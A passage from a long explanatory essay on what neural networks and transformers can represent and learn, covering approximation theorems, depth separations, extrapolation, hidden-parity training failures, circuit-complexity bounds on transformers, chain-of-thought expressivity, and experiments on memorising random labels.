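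Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and gives no recipe for the weights, but for one input and ReLUs a construction is easy to write down. Three ReLUs make a triangular bump around a point t:

bump(x) = [ReLU(x − t + δ) − 2·ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(x − t − δ)] / δ

The bump has height 1 at t and is zero at distances of δ or more from t. If we place one bump at each of a row of points spaced δ apart, multiply each bump by the value of f at its point, and add them up, we get a function that connects the corresponding points on the graph of f with straight lines. For f(x) = x² and points 0.1 apart, the error is at most 0.0025, and halving the spacing divides the largest error by four.

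This construction is a lookup table that blends neighbouring entries, which is close to how Watson and Chollet describe a trained language model. So the theorem refutes the representation claim for continuous functions on a bounded region, but it does not count against the learning claim. It is consistent with the view that networks only fit curves.

Cybenko also dealt with functions that jump, such as a yes-or-no decision. A continuous network cannot match a jump exactly, but it can come within ε of such a function everywhere except on a region of volume at most ε, typically a thin strip along the boundary between yes and no.

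If one fixes the width and adds layers instead, the layers must have a minimum width for the network to be able to approximate every continuous function. For ReLU networks with d inputs and one output, that minimum is d + 1. With one input, for example, a layer of width d has a single ReLU, so its output cannot rise in one place and fall in another. The same is true of a chain of such layers, so no number of them can produce a hump. The representation claim is therefore true for networks this narrow, but adding one unit per layer makes it false.

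The theorem leaves open how large m has to be, what the network does outside the bounded region, and whether training would find the weights.

### How many units an approximation needs

With two inputs, the bumps must cover a square instead of a line, so a spacing of a tenth takes about a hundred of them. With d inputs, a spacing of δ takes about (1/δ)^d units. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a spacing of a tenth would take about 10^784 units, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No design avoids this growth in size for all continuous functions with a given limit on their steepness. Such a function can vary almost independently from one grid cell to the next, so storing an arbitrary one, in a network or elsewhere, takes memory that grows exponentially with d.

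But the functions people care about are not arbitrary. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron identified a class of functions for which the number of inputs drops out of the rate. Many functions are mixtures of waves. Let f̃(w) be the strength of the wave with frequency w in the mixture, where w is a list of d numbers, and define

C = ∫ ‖w‖·|f̃(w)| dw

so that C is large if f contains a lot of rapid variation. Then some network with one hidden layer of about m S-shaped units has an average squared error of at most 4r²C²/m on inputs within a distance r of the origin. If r is 1 and C is 5, then 10,000 units bring the average squared error down to 0.01, whether there are two inputs or 784.

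The reason is that we can treat f as an average over an enormous population of units. If we draw m of them at random, the error depends on the sample size m. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

The bound limits only the average error, so the network may still be badly wrong on rare inputs. C can also grow very quickly with d, and for a function such as "this picture contains a cat" hardly anyone could say how large C is. Barron's theorem shows that a function with many inputs doesn't necessarily need a large network, but it can't show that a small network is enough for a particular task.

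### What depth adds

Adding layers can be much cheaper than widening one. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved this with a function that, between 0 and 1, rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Feeding that output into a second copy of T therefore produces two triangles, so T(T(x)) has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2^k. With k = 10, twenty ReLUs in ten layers produce 1,024 pieces and 512 peaks. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 ReLUs to produce the same zigzag, because each ReLU adds at most one bend. With k = 20, the deep network uses 40 ReLUs, while the single-layer network needs more than a million.

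Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), gives the general rule behind this. Adding a function with *a* straight pieces to one with *b* pieces yields at most *a* + *b* pieces, while feeding one into the other can yield up to *a*·*b*. A network with *L* layers of *m* ReLUs therefore has at most (2*m*)^*L* pieces along any line, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

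The 2016 theorem shows that shallow networks below a certain size cannot even come close to the zigzag. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units will miss by an average of at least 1/64. At k = 10 the result is weak, because the deep network has 3,012 units and the theorem only excludes shallow ones with up to 1,024. At k = 20 the deep network has 24,012 units, and a twenty-layer network with a million units still cannot get its average error below 1/64.

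It is less clear how much this applies to practical networks, because the zigzag is easily disrupted. Ten copies of T multiply a small disturbance by 1,024, so an error of 0.001 just after the input can change the output completely. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) points out that slightly different weights can make such repeated maps behave very differently. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth disappears if networks are measured by the size of their weights instead of their number of units. On that measure, the size of a network that computes the zigzag grows exponentially with k at any depth. If the triangle is scaled down to a sixth of its height, repeating it produces no new peaks and only shrinks it, to an eighteenth after two copies. So depth can save an exponential number of units, but the best-known example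 needs steep weights in exactly the right places, and training may seldom produce anything like it.

### Outside the range of the data

Universal approximation guarantees nothing outside the bounded region, but we can work out how a ReLU network behaves there. As the input moves away from the origin in a straight line, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off at most once, and each later one switches a finite number of times. After the last switch, every ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so the network's output changes at a constant rate as the input moves farther out.

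If a network has learned x² between −1 and 1 and continues past 1 in a straight line with the correct slope of 2, its output for x = 10 is 19 instead of 100. A larger network of the same kind can follow the curve more closely within that range, but its output still eventually becomes a straight line.

That argument doesn't show how soon the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on several curved functions, and straight lines fitted to the predictions beyond the data always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, across different depths, widths and training settings. They also proved that the output approaches a straight line at a definite rate, but only for networks with one hidden layer under idealised conditions, including infinite width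 and infinitely small training steps.

The same work shows that networks do extrapolate correctly when the target function is linear and the training data lie in every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or some inputs were always positive. Networks with other nonlinearities extrapolated well when the nonlinearity resembled the target function. For example, a network with squared units and a single hidden layer could extrapolate a quadratic function, but a deeper one with the same units couldn't.

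Xu and colleagues used this to explain why graph networks, which pass numbers between the connected points of a graph, can handle graphs much larger than those they trained on. One can find the shortest distance from a starting point to a town by adding each neighbouring town's shortest distance to the length of the road connecting the two towns, then taking the smallest total. If the designer builds in that last step, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Networks built this way gave good predictions on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, shapes and road lengths.

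A critic can fairly reply that the designer supplied the hard part, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right nonlinearity takes knowledge of the task or a long search through possible designs. Their results support the learning claim for plain ReLU networks on curved functions, but not for every design. They apply only loosely to language models, whose inputs are tokens from a fixed list, so a longer sum is a longer sequence rather than a larger number.

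### Learning a hidden parity

Training can fail even when the test inputs come from the same source as the training data. Suppose there are d binary inputs, and each label shows whether the number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of them is odd or even. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random inputs labelled in this way. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, although 3d/2 are enough to represent every such rule. As d grew, the accuracy after a given amount of training fell. At around d = 30, the networks still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

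The parities of any two different subsets of the input bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that computes the parity of 14 of the 15 relevant bits is therefore right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Gradient descent improves a network through small steps that each reduce the error, but almost no small step reduces the error on this problem.

One can put a number on this. With squared error, the gradient for a single weight is proportional to

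E[p·q] − E[h·q]

where p is the network's output, h is the correct label (written as +1 or −1), q is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, and E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden rule. There are 2^d possible rules, and no two of them are correlated. For a set of functions like that, the squares of E[h·q] for all the rules add up to at most E[q²], by a many-dimensional version of Pythagoras's theorem. For a rule picked at random, the square is therefore at most E[q²]/2^d on average. With 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that carries information about the rule is typically no more than about 1/33,000 of the size of q. With 100 inputs it is less than one part in 10^15, which is easily lost in rounding errors.

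The calculation applies to any network design, so adding layers or units doesn't help in this case. The limit comes from the training method. Forty random examples are normally enough to determine the rule for 30 inputs. Each example is a linear equation about which inputs belong to the subset, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the standard school method for simultaneous equations solves them in a fraction of a second.

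The result has limits even for gradient descent. The calculation uses the average over all inputs, but in practice each step uses only a small batch of examples, whose labels have not averaged out. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities from carefully chosen starting weights, in a practical number of steps that grows only as a power of d. Choosing those weights doesn't require knowing the hidden subset. Ordinary training starts from random weights, though, so the proof doesn't contradict the failures in the experiment.

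Giving a network intermediate results during training can also help a great deal. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small pictures at once, each with a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained on this label alone learned slowly, and made no progress in 20,000 steps when the sets had enough pictures. Networks also given the correct slope for each picture needed only 2,500 steps to learn the task.

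Hidden parity is an extreme case, since on most tasks learning part of the rule improves performance. A language model that has learned only which words are common predicts text better than chance, and it can improve by learning which words go together. The result proves that ordinary training can't learn some simple rules, but it doesn't establish how many of the rules behind useful tasks are like parity.

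### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite a more sweeping result, the no-free-lunch theorem, against all learning machines. David Wolpert published a general form of it in 1996. Under the theorem, every learning method is equally good on inputs it hasn't seen when averaged over all possible functions, however many inputs there are. For yes-or-no functions, that means it is right half the time. For example, three binary digits give eight possible inputs and 256 possible yes-or-no functions. If a learner has seen the correct outputs for six inputs, four functions fit what it has seen. For each of the two remaining inputs, two of those functions output 1 and two output 0, so any prediction is right for half of them.

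It follows that no method can learn without some built-in preference for some functions over others. Minsky and Papert made a similar point in 1969: "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They anticipated the objection that people are universal learners, and replied that brains and human culture already have a great deal of structure.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that networks must fail on real tasks, because it averages over all functions equally, and nearly all functions are patternless. A function of 30 binary inputs is a table with more than a billion entries, and a typical one has no description much shorter than the table. Nobody wants to learn such a function, and nobody could, since the theorem applies to people and every other learning method too. A network's success depends on whether the functions it tends to learn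 suit the tasks that occur in practice. Those tendencies depend on its design and training, which the theorem doesn't address.

### Chollet's claim about programs

Chollet claimed in 2017 that most programs are beyond neural networks, either because no network of practical size can represent them or because training can't find a network that does. With these results, we can judge the two reasons separately.

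If "most programs" means most functions, the first half of the claim is true but matters little. Telgarsky proved that a network with a given number of weights, tested on enough data points, will get at least a quarter of them wrong for nearly every random labelling. But a random labelling also has no short program, so networks are at no disadvantage to ordinary software here.

If it means programs that people would want to write, the first half is mostly false for inputs of limited length. Computers run every program using simple logical operations, which small pieces of network can reproduce exactly. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is "x and y", and 1 − x is "not x". A program that finishes in a reasonable number of steps therefore has a matching network of reasonable size, if the network can have as many layers as the computation needs. Practical networks have a fixed number of layers,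 and what that rules out in a single forward pass is a separate question in the theory of circuits. A construction like this is also less general than a program, because it needs a new and larger network for each input length, while one short sorting program works for lists of every length.

The second half of Chollet's claim, about training, is better supported. A small network can represent hidden parity, a program of a few lines, but ordinary gradient descent fails to find it. Plain ReLU networks also fail to continue a curve as simple as x² beyond their training data. These proofs and experiments cover only particular functions. Chollet's claim was strong because it was about most of the programs people want, and nobody has proved anything about most of those programs.

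Chollet has also shifted his emphasis from what networks can represent to what training finds, though the 2025 textbook keeps the old wording. The textbook concedes that discrete programs can be embedded in a network, which gives up most of the argument based on limits to representation. Its example of unreliable addition concerns what gradient descent finds, since a network can represent addition. Chollet's 2026 complaint about recombining knowledge is likewise about what training has produced, not what the weights could express.

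## Proofs about what a fixed number of layers can compute, and what extra steps add

A language model can't add layers when a question needs a longer computation. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time, memory or hardware they need, includes proofs about what a model with a fixed number of layers can't compute, and about how much more it can compute when it writes down intermediate steps.

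### Circuits and three classes of problem

A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates that each take bits (0 or 1) as input and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit has no loops, and its last gate gives a yes-or-no answer. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer, so depth measures how many operations must happen one after another.

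Each circuit takes a fixed number of bits, so a problem needs a separate circuit for every input length n, and theorists study how size and depth grow with n. They call growth polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Three classes matter most for transformers:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with the same depth for every input length, using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs.
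- TC0 has the same definition, except that the circuits may also contain majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if every step depends on the one before.

AC0 lies inside TC0, and TC0 lies inside P. Majority gates add power because they can count. With some inputs fixed at 1 or 0, a majority gate can check whether at least j of the others are 1, for any j. For example, if a gate has seven inputs and two are fixed at 1, it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the other five are 1. Let Tj be 1 if at least j items in a list are 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum T1 − T2 + T3 − … gives the list's parity and needs only checks of this kind, so parity is in TC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the 1980s that it isn't in AC0. Huang, Wen and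 colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that TC0 also contains sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers.

### Why one forward pass stays in TC0

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about transformers and circuits. The central theorem is that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. Numbers of this length can record a position in the text, since counting to a million takes only 20 bits.

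The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Many parts, such as multiplying two numbers or applying a ReLU, take in only c·log n bits for some constant c. Those bits have n^c settings, so a circuit can have one AND gate for each setting and join them with OR gates. Its size is polynomial in n, and its depth doesn't depend on n.

Attention, the step at which each position collects information from the others, needs more than this because it averages over up to n positions. To add the n numbers, the circuit uses majority gates to count the 1s in each binary column, then combines the column totals in a constant number of further levels. Division also takes constant depth. One layer of the transformer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth. If that depth is 20, fifty layers become a circuit of depth 1,000, whether the input has ten words or ten million.

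Letting the number of values per layer grow as n², or any other fixed power of n, doesn't take the network beyond TC0. The circuit gets more gates but keeps the same depth, and TC0 already allows any polynomial number of gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that this bound is tight, meaning that transformers with polynomial width and O(log n) bits of precision can solve every problem in TC0. Exponential width would exceed the bound, since the network could then store the answer to every possible input, but such a lookup table is impractically large even for short inputs.

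Numerical precision matters more than width for these limits. If the numbers have a fixed number of bits, one position's share of an average rounds to zero once the input is long enough, and the transformer can compute only what AC0 circuits can. The same limit applies under unique hard attention, a simplified design in which each position takes information from only one other.

### Following five cups

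Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and someone reads out a long list of swaps, each naming two positions. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, then swapping 2 and 5 gives BECDA, and then swapping 1 and 3 gives CEBDA. The problem is to find the order after n swaps. The obvious method takes n steps, because which cups each swap moves depends on the swaps before it.

A faster method uses the fact that any two neighbouring instructions combine into one rearrangement of the five positions, which we can look up in a small table. If we merge all the neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The problem is therefore in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve using gates with at most two inputs and a depth proportional to log n. NC1 contains TC0.

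With majority gates, a constant number of rounds is enough for two cups, because the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and parity is in TC0. It probably isn't enough for five cups, because David Barrington proved in 1986 that one can rewrite any problem in NC1 as a list of rearrangements of five objects.

Barrington's method makes the rearrangements depend on the input bits. Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, and the input bits are x and y. The first instruction swaps positions 1 and 2 if x is 1, and the second swaps positions 2 and 3 if y is 1. The third and fourth instructions repeat the first two. If x is 0, only the swaps of positions 2 and 3 can happen, and they cancel. If y is 0, the swaps of positions 1 and 2 cancel too. If both bits are 1, the cups end up in the order CAB. The final order differs from ABC only if both bits are 1, so the four instructions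 compute the AND of x and y.

To encode a larger formula, one applies this trick to rearrangements that the trick itself produced. With four or fewer objects, everything cancels after at most three rounds. With five, one can choose rearrangements that never cancel, so the trick can be repeated as often as necessary. Each round makes the list four times longer, so a circuit of depth log n becomes a list of only polynomial length. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so lists of swaps are just as general.

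A constant-depth solution for five cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC1. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation between the two classes as widely believed but unproven. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta noted that whether TC0 equals P was still an open question. If the two are equal, a constant number of layers would be enough for everything ordinary programs can do in polynomial time.

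Researchers have proved very little about what general circuits cannot do, although this is changing quickly. In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that circuits need more than a linear number of steps to check whether a list's items are all different. Until then, every known lower bound for problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to the size of the input, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

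In the same week, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. A day later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP no longer felt far away. The separation of TC0 from NC1 may therefore be proved soon, but for now the claim that one forward pass cannot follow five cups through arbitrarily long lists depends on that unproved separation.

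### What written steps add

The cups are easy for a transformer that can write out its working. It writes the order after the first swap, then the order after the second, and so on. Each forward pass has to carry out only one swap, and the tokens already written tell it where to start. Kolaitis and Sengupta bring together results on how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps it can write:

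| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All problems that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

The result in the log n row holds for softmax attention, which practical models use and which gives every position some weight. The results for n and for polynomially many steps hold for averaging hard attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score. All three results use numbers with O(log n) bits. A 2026 theorem by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues shows that softmax transformers with this precision can also simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

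Log n steps add nothing, even though a transformer that writes ten tokens runs ten passes, because there are few possible texts that short. If each token is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 texts of ten tokens. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether every token in a text is the one the transformer would have written at that point, and then use the one text that passes. With n tokens, the number of possible texts is exponential in n, and this shortcut no longer works.

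For polynomially many steps, half of the result is simple to prove. Each pass takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes does too, and the transformer can't compute anything outside P. The other half requires a transformer that can imitate any program, and the proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the symbol under the head and the current state, the rules determine what to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next.

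A transformer can't erase or overwrite what it has written, so it records the machine's steps rather than keeping a copy of the tape. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its new state. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the movements so far, which gives the head's position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in that cell and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

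Suppose the head starts at cell 5, writes a 1 and moves right, then writes a 0 in cell 6 and moves left. The movements add up to zero, so the head is back at cell 5, where the last symbol written was a 1. If the head reaches a cell it has never visited, the symbol there comes from the original input.

Attention computes averages, not sums, so after t steps it gives the head's position divided by t. Because t is different at each step, the transformer can't compare positions directly. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal solved this by also computing 1/t and rescaling the pair of numbers to a standard length. This cancels the shared factor of 1/t, so equal positions produce equal pairs. Practical transformers already contain a rescaling operation of this kind, called layer normalisation.

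These results refute the representation claim for any function a computer can compute, provided the transformer can write enough steps. Unlike a network of logic gates, the transformer can use the same weights for every input length. Some Turing machines can run any program they receive as input, so a single transformer can too.

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved something similar for recurrent networks, which feed their own values back in at the next step and so can run for as long as necessary. They showed that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine by storing the tape in the digits of its values. In decimal notation, adding 7 to 0.352 and dividing by 10 gives 0.7352, which puts a new symbol in front of the old ones. But the number of digits has to grow with the tape, while real hardware keeps a fixed number and rounds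 off the rest. A transformer that writes out its steps needs far less precision because its memory is in the text.

The number of layers can also grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that if it grows with log n, transformers can solve problems that are probably outside TC0, including ones like the five cups. Such a network can repeat the same few layers, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one more repetition.

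A model may need many extra steps to do a task. *Limits of Deep Learning* proves a limit on state space models, an alternative to transformers that compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size. With one layer, these models can't efficiently combine functions over large sets of inputs. Even with chain of thought, the number of steps they need grows unfavourably as the combination becomes more complex.

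These constructions prove only that suitable weights exist. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds such weights in a simplified case. Their one-layer transformer trained on short problems in which a sequence of instructions changes a state, with the intermediate states written out. It learned to solve them even when the states were arrangements of five objects. It also solved much longer problems than those in training when exactly one instruction led from any state to any other, as when it tracked the whole arrangement. When it tracked only one object, it succeeded only up to a fixed multiple of the training length, because many rearrangements move an object to the same place and the network's attention was less sharply focused.

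In that case the network could extend its range by training on its own worked solutions, doubling the length at each stage. This proves that training can produce a general procedure and not only interpolation, though for a much simpler network and task than those of a practical language model.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

If depth and width contribute different things, how a model grows matters as well as how much it grows. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proposed in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (July 2025) that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and simulating physical systems, requires more steps that depend on one another, not just more parallel computation. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. Both may take the same total amount of work, but a solver can fill in many blanks in the easy puzzles independently, while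 each blank in the hard one depends on others, so adding processors speeds up only the easy puzzles.

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n, and inherently serial if they can't. By this definition the five cups are a parallel problem, although a fixed number of layers is probably too few for them. Rule 110, a cellular automaton like those in the experiments by Finzi and colleagues, is a better example of a serial problem. Predicting a cell after n steps is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. A parallel shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore give one for every problem in P. Billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can also imitate any computer, so exact prediction of physical systems is serial in the same sense.

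Feedforward networks, single-pass transformers and state space models can't solve such problems in general, on the usual assumption that some problems in P are inherently serial. Recurrent networks, networks that repeat their layers and transformers with chain of thought may be able to. But extra passes don't automatically give a model this ability. Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise over many passes, remain in TC0 if the network they run on each pass is in TC0.

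This gives the saturation claim some support, but only for one way of scaling. If a model has to answer immediately, making it wider will eventually stop helping on serial problems. Having it write longer solutions avoids that limit, and developers have been doing this since 2024. The hypothesis also goes further than the proofs. Liu and colleagues list mathematical question answering among the serial problems, but acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general even if most cases in practice can be solved in parallel. An approximate answer may also be good enough.

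### An experiment on serial depth

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested whether the distinction matters on standard language-model benchmarks. Kurtulush started from a theorem by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions one after another if the input is long enough compared with the amount of information each layer can pass on. Unlike the results on five cups, the theorem doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. But for the smallest model in the experiment, it applies only to prompts whose length is a number with more than 10^34 digits, so Kurtulush used it only as motivation.

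The experiment tested three small models from 2024 under two conditions. They either had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, or could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens. The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU (knowledge questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (164 short programming tasks). Kurtulush used 800 questions from each of the first four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without written reasoning and then with it.

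| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written reasoning added between 54 and 68 percentage points on the two mathematics tests and less than 5 on the two tests of knowledge. Direct answers on the mathematics tests got worse as problems needed more steps. On GSM8K, the largest model's direct answers were right 54% of the time on problems that took two or three steps and 18% of the time on those that took four to six. With written reasoning, it scored 95% and 92%. The gap stayed about as large when Kurtulush used a version of the test with different names and numbers, so the models hadn't simply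 memorised the answers.

One would expect this pattern if a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. But the models that wrote out their reasoning also did far more computation in total, and Kurtulush notes that this could explain the results equally well. Giving the models meaningless filler text to process could help distinguish the two explanations, since it adds computation without adding dependent steps, but the experiment didn't include this test.

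The lack of improvement on MMLU and ARC is also hard to interpret, because the direct scores were already high and the training data may have included the questions. Kurtulush had also predicted that written reasoning would make the answers on MMLU worse, which didn't happen. The only significant drop was in the smallest model's programming score, and it remains unexplained.

The complexity classes fit these tests loosely. Kurtulush labels GSM8K as P-complete, but GSM8K's problems take two to eight steps, and a complexity class describes problems that can grow without limit. Another language model independently classified individual questions to check their labels, and the agreement was well below the target Kurtulush had set in advance.

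In discussing earlier research, Kurtulush also wrongly writes that transformers provably cannot compute parity "regardless of scale", citing a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn. Hahn's proof covers hard attention, and it extends to soft attention only under extra assumptions about how smoothly the network responds to changes in its input. Parity is in TC0, where Kurtulush's own table puts a version of it. Huang and colleagues note that transformers with constant depth and O(log n) bits of precision can compute it without writing any steps. Learning a hidden parity from examples is very hard for gradient descent, but that is a limit on training rather than on what transformers can compute.

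### "Hallucination Stations"

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a much broader claim, that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when a task of size n takes about n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the number of input tokens, N. They calculate that a transformer's attention takes about N²·d operations in a single pass, where d is the number of numbers per token, however difficult the question is. On the small Llama model they measured, any 17-token prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. A task that needs more operations than a pass provides cannot be done correctly in that pass.

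The argument works for one-token answers. A theorem from the 1960s guarantees that, for any given polynomial, some yes-or-no questions take more steps than it allows, so a number of steps set by a fixed formula like N²·d can't be enough for all of them. But a language model runs another forward pass for every token it writes, as Sikka and Sikka describe at the start of their own paper. One of their examples is listing every string of k tokens. With two tokens to choose from, there are 2^k strings, so a model that lists them runs at least 2^k passes. The limit on the computation available in one pass doesn't prevent the model from writing the list, though the list soon becomes too long for anyone to write.

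Their other examples have similar problems. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method. If the prompt contains both matrices, N is at least 2n², so even one pass has at least 4n⁴·d operations available. The ordinary method also isn't the fastest. In 2026, OpenAI's models proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4.

They also consider checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say takes about 10^17 comparisons. Comparing the route with every other one does take that many, but a textbook method that reuses the shortest partial routes takes about 400 million steps. A laptop can run this method in seconds, so a model that can run code only needs to write the program.

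Sikka and Sikka expected the objection about many passes and gave two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit, though they described these as intuitive and left a rigorous analysis for later. The first is that each step still uses the same amount of computation and may itself be too hard for a single pass. This is not an obstacle for any problem in P, because the results on written steps show that the computation can always be broken into steps small enough for one pass. The second is that models have too few tokens for many complex tasks. This is a fair practical point, since a task that takes 10^17 written steps is out of reach for any present model, but the limit is then the amount of computation available, and it rises as models are given more tokens.

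### Long inputs, ordinary inputs and trained weights

Complexity classes are defined over inputs of every length, including lengths nobody will use. A transformer that merged neighbouring swaps in pairs, using two layers for each round, could follow more than four billion swaps in one pass through 64 layers. No current model accepts a prompt that long. The proof that a fixed depth is probably insufficient for five cups therefore doesn't rule out a network that gets every list of practical length right.

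Such proofs also concern the hardest inputs. A network that fails on one arrangement in a billion hasn't solved the problem by their standard, but it may still be very useful. Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. If a language model loses track of the cups after 50 swaps in a single pass, the TC0 bound can't explain the failure, because a network of the same depth could have handled far more. Finding the cause would require testing the model or examining what its weights compute.

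Some critics appeal to limits that no amount of computation removes. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

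Researchers have used such arguments to prove that language models must sometimes give false answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) notes that the practical implications of these theorems need careful discussion. The halting problem is unsolvable for a calculator, a supercomputer and a program written by hand. Programmers still check every day whether particular programs stop, and the theorem doesn't prevent a neural network from doing the same.

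## What trained networks have been found to compute inside

To test the claim that training yields only interpolation, researchers can also check what a trained network has memorised or work out what its weights compute.

### Memorising random labels

Some of the best-known evidence that networks can memorise comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a network could learn the labels only by memorising them. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reproduced the label of every training picture. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang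 and colleagues did not have to change the training settings, and training took only a small multiple of the time needed with the real labels.

They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. The network uses d weights to compute a weighted sum that is different for every example, which puts the examples in order along a line. Each of its n ReLUs switches on just before one example, so it can correct the output for that example without changing the output for earlier ones. CIFAR10 pictures have 3,072 inputs, so 103,072 weights would be enough to memorise the labels of all 50,000 training pictures.

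With the real labels, the same design also fitted the training set perfectly, and it classified 86% of new pictures correctly even without the usual measures to discourage memorising. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this is puzzling because, on the classical account, a learner does well on new cases only if it is limited to fairly simple functions, and a network that can fit any labels has no such limit. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong ones and still learned from the right ones. Their accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of random labels rose.

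So a network that can memorise everything may still do more than memorise. But a program that blended the labels of similar training pictures would also get many new pictures right, so the 86% is compatible with the learning claim.

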